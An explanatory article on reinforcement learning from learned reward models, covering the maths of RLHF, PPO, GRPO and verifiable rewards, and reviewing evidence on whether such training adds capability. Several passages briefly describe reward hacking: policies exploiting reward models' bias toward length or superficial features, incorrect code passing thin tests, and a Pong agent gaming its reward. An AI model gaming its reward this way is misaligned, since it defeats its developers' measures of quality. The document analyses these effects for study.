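# Reinforcement learning from learned reward models as a source of general AI capability gains

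## What is a learned reward model, and how is a language model trained against one?

A learned reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would be more likely to prefer. Developers train it on records of human choices between responses. They then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system, in this case a language model, so that its own trial outputs receive more reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to text soon afterwards. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

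RLHF became popular as a way to get models to do what users ask. People disagree about whether it also makes models more capable, partly because they use the word "capability" for different measurements. Distinguishing those measurements requires some understanding of how RLHF works.

### The base model, SFT and the policy

In pre-training, a network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of why this falls short. A coding assistant should recognize common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write code like the rare good programmers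 in its training data. And a model should not assert a misconception in half of its answers on a subject just because half of all people believe it.

The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model is trained to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT model. The model being trained is now called the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy spreads probability over a huge number of possible responses, and training moves probability from some of them to others.

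Improving a language model requires a measure of quality. In chess, the rules determine who won. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or good advice, and crude substitutes, such as counting the words an answer shares with a model answer, penalise a clear explanation that uses different words. Asking people for marks out of ten also works poorly, because one person's seven is another's five. Asking which of two answers is better avoids both problems. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and many people who could not write a good sonnet can pick the better of two. Something similar seems to hold for neural networks. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* argues that comparing two responses is easier to learn than generating good ones.

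### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

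If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the higher-scoring response has a 73% predicted probability of being preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook often called the RLHF Book, derives the resulting loss for one comparison, where $r_w$ is the score of the response the labeller chose and $r_l$ the score of the other:

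$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the labeller chose the response that scored 1.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeller chose the one that scored 0.2, the loss is 1.31 and the push on the scores is 2.7 times as strong. Comparisons the network already predicts well therefore change it little.

Since only the gap matters, a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues had to shift the scores so that their labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt, even one that differs between prompts, does not change the predicted preferences or the policy that is best under the objective set out below. So comparisons between answers to the same prompt contain no direct information about whether either answer was right, and when two wrong proofs are compared,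 one is still marked as better.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next token, has been replaced with a small linear layer. The new layer converts the internal state at the end of the response into one number. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. All the reward models had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

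These reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any model could predict their choices. If labellers are interchangeable and every pair is equally contested, a perfect predictor of the majority view would score about 84%. The same predictor would score only about 73% if the pairs are a mix of obvious cases and ones where labellers split evenly. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case holds, so it doesn't establish that the reward models had reached the ceiling.

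Giving each response a single score also makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Actual preferences can be circular, in which case no set of scores fits them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists other departures from the model: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well, and practice in the field supports this. But the score is still a proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, the response's true quality, which is never observed during training.

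### The objective, and what β does

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to maximise the average score. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from that copy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the policy's answers, which would otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Without enough restraint, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

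This objective has an exact solution, which both Rafailov and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, write out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the SFT model has just two responses to a prompt, a mediocre one it gives 90% of the time and a better one it gives 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.2. With $\beta = 1$, the share of the better response rises from 10% to 23%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 86%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%. Each nat of divergence from the SFT model has to raise the expected reward by at least β. A high β therefore leaves the SFT model almost unchanged, while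 a low β makes it follow the reward model almost entirely, including where the reward model is wrong.

The solution also bears on whether RLHF can create abilities. It multiplies the SFT model's probabilities, so the ideal outcome is a reweighting of what that model could already produce. A response with zero probability stays at zero, and a very rare one needs a much higher reward than its alternatives to become common. For a response that the SFT model produces once in a billion samples to become as likely as one it produces almost every time, its reward has to be about 21β higher. This limit is loose in practice, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every string of tokens, and a correct proof that would have turned up once in a billion attempts is effectively new to anyone using the model.

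In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by solving the equation for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, DPO can learn only from preference data, whereas the methods described next accept any reward.

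### One step of training

Those methods are policy gradients. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the parameters then change according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than average the result was. The update makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* treats the rest of the subject as variations on this formula, and describes runs that repeat the step over thousands or even millions of batches. Developers usually apply the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward before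 the update.

The policy learns from responses it produced itself, so training can't reinforce an approach it never tries. The reward typically arrives once, at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, gives every token the same credit, which works but is noisy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a value model and a limit on each update. The value model is another large network that estimates, at each point in a response, how much reward is still to come, so that credit can differ from token to token. To limit each update, PPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further out no longer improves the training objective. PPO needs a lot of memory because it uses four models: the policy, the reference copy, the reward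 model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024, drops the value model. It draws a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt and grades each against the group, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out:

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Say the group has eight responses to a mathematics problem, and two are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing. With rewards of this all-or-nothing kind, then, GRPO learns only from problems that the policy solves some of the time. *DéjàQ* (2026) credits it with simplicity and better stability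 than PPO.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which many RLHF papers call rejection sampling, uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The language model generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is kept. This does not change the language model's parameters. The RLHF Book names several early systems that used reward models as filters in this way, including OpenAI's WebGPT, Anthropic's first helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

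Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts. With 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of getting at least one right. Picking from those 16 with a perfect scorer would therefore give a correct answer 81% of the time, while picking at random would give one 10% of the time. Real reward models fall somewhere between, and their success rate directly measures how useful their scores are for finding correct answers. But best-of-$n$ requires generating $n$ responses for every answer delivered. Reinforcement learning uses the extra computation during training instead, so that a single response comes closer to the best of many.

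### Where the reward comes from

The policy-gradient step works the same way wherever the reward comes from, and developers now use three sources. One is the scalar reward model described so far. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) identifies its two main weaknesses: it learns superficial features that happened to go with preferred answers, which a policy can then exploit, and it needs a large number of human comparisons.

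A model judge, or generative reward model, is a language model that assesses a response in words before giving a verdict. Lambert reproduces an early prompt for one from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge must compare two answers on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its comparison briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish with A, B or a tie. A judge can work without new human comparisons, and changing its criteria takes only a new prompt. Lambert reports that model judges have tended to score lower than scalar reward models on tests of reward models, though the judges he cites date from 2024 and 2025.

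A rule-checked reward comes from a program. In the simplest form, given in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It can use the same objective as training against a reward model, including the KL penalty, with the 0 or 1 replacing the reward model's score. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls RLVR the standard approach to training after pre-training, based on results in mathematics, science and coding. *Soft-SVeRL* describes these rewards as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them. That is a fair description of matching a number, but less so of testing code, since an incorrect program can pass a thin set of tests. The larger limitation is that most of what people ask of a language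 model has no reference answer.

Some learned reward models predict correctness rather than preference, which blurs the line between learned and rule-checked rewards. An outcome reward model is trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and it estimates the probability that a solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model does the same for each step of the reasoning. Both are subject to all the errors that a learned score can have, but a program can often supply the labels for final answers. When a laboratory reports that a model improved through "a reward model", it matters whether that reward model was trained to predict preference, correct outcomes or correct steps.

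### Three things called a capability gain

Suppose reinforcement learning has improved a model. The claim can rest on any of three measurements.

RLHF most directly targets human preference, measured by how often people choose the new model's outputs over the old model's. People may choose the new outputs more often because the answers are better, but also because the layout is clearer, the tone is more suitable, or the new model gives an answer where the old one rambled. A preference rate does not separate these reasons.

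Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. It requires problems with checkable answers and measures reliability, which is what most users notice.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. At large $k$, pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all, even if rarely.

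Pass@1 and pass@k can come apart completely. Imagine a test of 100 problems and a model that solves 60 of them in 10% of its attempts and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@64 is almost exactly 60%. Now consider two different outcomes of training:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 60% |
| Success rate on the 60 problems rises from 10% to 80% | 48% | 60% |
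| Ten of the 40 unsolved problems become solvable, in 5% of attempts | 6.5% | 70% |

The middle row's model has a pass@1 eight times the original's, but it solves no problem that the original could not have solved in 64 tries. The bottom row's model has gained an ability the original lacked, but a test that allows only one attempt per problem would barely show it.

Pass@k can also mislead, because random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options reaches 99% at $k = 16$. A high score is informative only when a lucky guess is unlikely or someone also checks the reasoning. A gain in pass@1 is no less important in practice. A model that completes each step of a twenty-step task with 90% probability completes the whole task 12% of the time, while one with 99% probability per step completes it 82% of the time. Users will see this as a new ability, even if each step was already within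 the old model's reach.

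## What did models gain when they were first trained this way?

Learned reward models first proved useful for training agents to control simulated robots and play video games. Those agents started from random parameters, so any skill they ended with came from training against the reward. A language model still has nearly everything it learned in pre-training when it starts reinforcement learning, which makes the reward model's contribution much harder to isolate.

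### Robots and Atari games

Some goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. In their method, people watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ assigned a reward to every moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these:

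$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's observation and action at time $t$. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to clips. Because the score is a sum over moments, the agent received a reward at every step, although people judged only whole clips. While the agent trained against the current reward model, people compared new clips of its behaviour.

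The researchers first chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid that function from the agent, and used it only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent improved substantially on most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so its score rarely rises, whereas the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

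People took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25.

They then turned to behaviours that had no reward function. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. This is a very clear case of a new ability, since a random policy would practically never produce that sequence. But it was narrow, because each agent learned a single task.

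In one of their control experiments, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, and it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The reward model needed new judgements of the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. Their agents beat an agent trained only by imitation on seven of the nine, and exceeded human performance on two without receiving the game's score. At least in games, then, agents trained on human judgement could outperform humans.

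### Summaries of Reddit posts

An early attempt to apply the method to text produced summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought were poor. In response, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

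The task was to summarise Reddit posts, whose authors often add a short summary of their own. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. They then measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written, so a score above 50% meant that people preferred the model's summaries overall. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 61% after RLHF, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, scored 43%.

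On a seven-point scale, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model received the top mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human authors. Its summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, were almost as good as those of a same-sized model trained on news summaries, despite being only about half as long. So some of what it had learned about summarising applied beyond Reddit posts.

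Part of the advantage may come from better data, since the two methods did not use the same human effort. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations.

A second complication is that the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rate against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, which still left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Some of the advantage from length is legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage was where the RLHF models improved most. But the reward model also overvalued length. When labellers made small edits that improved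 a summary while shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The problem can be much worse where nothing limits length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based on length alone and reproduced most of the preference gains that RLHF had achieved over supervised models in their experiments. Because a policy can learn to write more without learning anything about the subject, a rise in preference is weak evidence of greater ability unless someone has controlled for length, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

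### InstructGPT and general instructions

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything customers asked GPT-3 to do. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the demonstrations and rank the responses. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few contractors.

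A better prompt closed much of this gap. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for text that, placed before the customer's request, would make GPT-3 follow instructions. InstructGPT's preference rate fell from 85% against GPT-3 alone to 71% against GPT-3 with the best of these prefixes, and the difference in Bradley-Terry scores fell from 1.73 to 0.90. If that scale is right, the prefix achieved about half of what fine-tuning had, without changing GPT-3's parameters, so at least that half was ability GPT-3 already had.

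Some of the gains were in accuracy as well as manner. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising a document, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

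InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. The researchers again found that GPT-3 could do these things with more careful prompting. In one example, a user asks what a list in a short program is for. GPT-3 responded with multiple-choice options, as if writing an exam, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. On repeated attempts, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. In the previous section's terms, this is a gain in pass@1 on a problem that GPT-3 could already solve.

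Other abilities got worse. Reinforcement learning on customer prompts lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, a test of everyday plausibility called HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. The name for such a loss is an alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training back into the reinforcement learning, by adding one term to the usual objective:

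$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pre-training text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the performance losses on every benchmark and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged behind GPT-3. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well. It lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP. One plausible reason is that the KL penalty acts only on responses to customer prompts, while the pre-training term also covers kinds of text that customers never asked for.

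Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally. Training the 175-billion-parameter model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to give their customers what they wanted than a hundredfold increase in model size. That conclusion is limited to customers' uses, which differed from the tasks in public benchmarks. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are common in public benchmarks, made up about 18%. A model can improve a great deal at the first kind of task without improving at the second.

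### An alignment bonus for large models

Soon afterwards, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which reported similar experiments on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they sought help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to score such replies low.

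The effect of RLHF on ability depended on model size. Small models did worse after RLHF on a set of standard tests covering general knowledge, common sense and story completion. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on average when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot testing), an improvement that Bai and colleagues called an alignment bonus. When the prompt also contained several worked examples (few-shot testing), the large models scored about the same as before.

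The large models improved only on tests without worked examples, which fits the view that RLHF mostly taught them to recognise what was being asked. Worked examples already show a base model what sort of answer the question calls for. If RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning, the large models should have improved on tests with examples too. Recognising the task still helps users, who rarely supply worked examples.

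Size may be only part of the reason small models scored worse after this training. Nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so its training data included little text like a small model's. Size also doesn't explain why OpenAI's models got worse at HellaSwag before OpenAI added pre-training text, while Anthropic's large models improved on the same test without it. The two groups used different base models, data and preparation before reinforcement learning, and neither group's experiments show which difference was responsible.

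Programming was a stricter test because a program can check the answers. Bai and colleagues took models that had already had extra training on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with hardly any code in it. The large models improved on HumanEval, where a model must complete a function so that it passes a set of tests. At 52 billion parameters, the gain held for every number of attempts they tried, from one (pass@1) to 100 (pass@100). This was unusual evidence for its time, since a gain at pass@100 could mean that the model had become able to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. But the researchers called the gains modest, and a base code model prompted with a couple of code examples did slightly better than the RLHF model, so prompting could produce the same improvement on this test without RLHF.

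Bai and colleagues also applied the lesson of the Pong experiment. As a policy improves, its replies become better than most of those the reward model learned from, and the reward model becomes less reliable. So for about five weeks they had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old, and retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. To check that the benefit did not come only from more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set came entirely from early models, and the other was an even mixture that included the newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

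The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time on replies from early models but only 67% on replies from the weekly ones. Fresh data helped, but as the policy improved, further improvements became harder to judge.

### How much was already in the base model?

By 2023, several results suggested that preference training had little effect on what large models knew. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training.

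*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) even found a small loss. The base model scored 3–5% higher than the released version on 14 medical datasets. However, multiple-choice questions are among the tests least likely to show a benefit from RLHF, because the format makes the task obvious and leaves no room for a rambling or badly organised answer. Equal scores on these questions are good evidence that RLHF added no knowledge, but weak evidence about its effect on longer work.

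The two versions of GPT-4 did differ on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and the RLHF model was much better. The exam results suggest that both versions had about the same knowledge, so RLHF most likely made the model less likely to repeat popular sayings and more likely to use what it had learned. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could also have come from training on them.

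RLHF also worsened the model's calibration, which accuracy scores do not measure. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. After post-training, its stated probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, and argues that benchmarks encourage it by scoring an admission of ignorance as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

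If pre-training supplies the knowledge, a model might need very little further training to become a good assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. People then compared the fine-tuned model's responses with those of commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They rated the fine-tuned model's response as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% with Google's Bard, and in 43% with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and later training teaches it which format to use with people.

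The LIMA experiment shows that a strong base model can become a decent assistant with very little data. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the models it compares were built on different base models, and a better base model could have made up for weaker fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LIMA itself, which would have tested RLHF's effect directly. LIMA's training data also reflected human preferences, since 400 of its 1,000 examples were highly voted answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. People still preferred GPT-4 to LIMA outright in 57% of comparisons.

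The evidence for the hypothesis is also weaker on tasks with checkable answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. So training after pre-training can improve measured ability as well as teach a conversational style, if its examples concern that ability. Both versions used supervised learning, so the result doesn't show what a reward model trained on general preferences would add.

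In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta made the main opposing claim, that RLHF was fundamentally responsible for language models writing better than human annotators on some tasks. They reasoned that annotators vary in skill, so a model trained to imitate them learns from their bad answers as well as their good ones. But annotators can usually agree on which of two answers is worse, so a reward model learns to give bad answers low scores, and the policy stops producing them.

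This explanation fits the summarisation results, where imitation fell short of the human-written summaries and RLHF surpassed them. It also fits a smaller finding by Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers preferred their best model to hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. The explanation is also consistent with the exam scores, because if a base model can already write at many levels of quality, training that removes its worst output will make its writing much better without adding knowledge. But Meta offered the explanation as an interpretation, not as the result of a controlled experiment.

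### Which kind of gain did each result show?

The table sorts the experiments by the three measurements of capability. The game and robot experiments fit these categories only loosely because they used a running score.

| | Human preference | Single attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots and games | Not the measure, except for new behaviours such as the backflip | Large gains on the hidden true score | Not measured, but the agents began with no skill |
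| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Large gain, with about a third of the lead over supervised training due to length | No checkable answers | Not measured |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Large gain, about half of it available from a prompt | Less invention and more truthful answers, but losses on some benchmarks | Not measured |
| Bai and colleagues, assistant | Large gain | Large models gained without worked examples and stayed level with them | Modest gain in coding, which a prompt could match |
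| OpenAI, GPT-4 before and after RLHF | Not compared | Level on exams, higher on TruthfulQA | Not measured |

There is strong evidence that raters preferred the answers of language models trained this way, even after accounting for length. There is also good evidence that these models succeeded more often on a single attempt where the base model tended to misread the task or repeat a common error, but the evidence is weak where the question already made the task clear. LIMA reports that a small set of good examples can produce much of the gain in preference without a reward model.

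Almost nobody measured the third kind of gain. In the one language experiment here that did, on HumanEval, a prompt could match the improvement. Training against a learned reward can create a skill from nothing, as the backflipping robot showed in 2017, but that robot practised a single task and received frequent fresh judgements of its attempts. The language models of 2020 to 2023 started with far more ability and had far less reinforcement learning relative to their size. Their results are mostly what one would expect if the training made existing abilities easier to use.

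## Why can training against a judge beat copying good answers?

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five can already solve it, but not reliably. To improve it by reinforcement learning, someone only has to recognise which of its own attempts are correct, rather than write correct solutions for it to copy, as imitation requires.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, whereas checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Researchers call the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the generation-verification gap. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but can't always find one quickly. But that belief concerns the hardest cases, so it leaves open whether a particular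 language model judges summaries or legal advice better than it writes them. Researchers have to measure this for each task, and the result can change as models grow.

### What an imperfect judge can do

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 20% of the time. A judge approves 90% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Developers collect 1,000 answers, throw away the ones the judge rejects, and train the model until its answers are correct as often as the approved ones are. Then they repeat the process.

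| Round | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Approved correct answers | Approved wrong answers | Share correct after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| 3 | 900 | 810 | 15 | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate in every round, but each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.90/0.15 = 6, so odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, then 9 to 1, then 54 to 1. The improvement depends only on this ratio. A stricter judge that approved 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would lead to the same percentages, although developers would have to generate three times as many answers. A judge that approved both kinds equally often would leave the odds unchanged.

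A model trained by imitation has no comparable way to improve on its source. If the example answers are right 60% of the time, a model that reproduces their distribution perfectly is also right 60% of the time, no matter how many more examples of the same quality it is trained on.

Filtering of this kind is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward. Let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge approves response $y$ to prompt $x$. With the logarithm of this probability as the reward, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective becomes:

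$$r(x,y) = \log a(x,y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; a(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its approval rate, which matches the result of one round of filtering. Setting $\beta = 1/2$ squares the approval rate and gives the result of two rounds, and $\beta = 1/3$ gives the result of three. The three models are 0.38, 1.15 and 1.49 nats from the original.

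The example assumes that every wrong answer has the same 15% chance of approval. Real judges approve some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Suppose one persuasive mistake made up 5% of the model's original answers and the judge approved it 95% of the time, while the average approval rate for all the original wrong answers was still 15%. Accuracy would peak at about 77% in the third round and then fall.

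### Ranking against imitation

Comparisons also show a model what to avoid, which good examples alone do not. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters either to imitate good answers or to tell better answers from worse ones. On tasks where the quality of answers varies by degree, such as summarising, learning from comparisons did much better than imitation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On tasks with only two outcomes, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods performed about the same.

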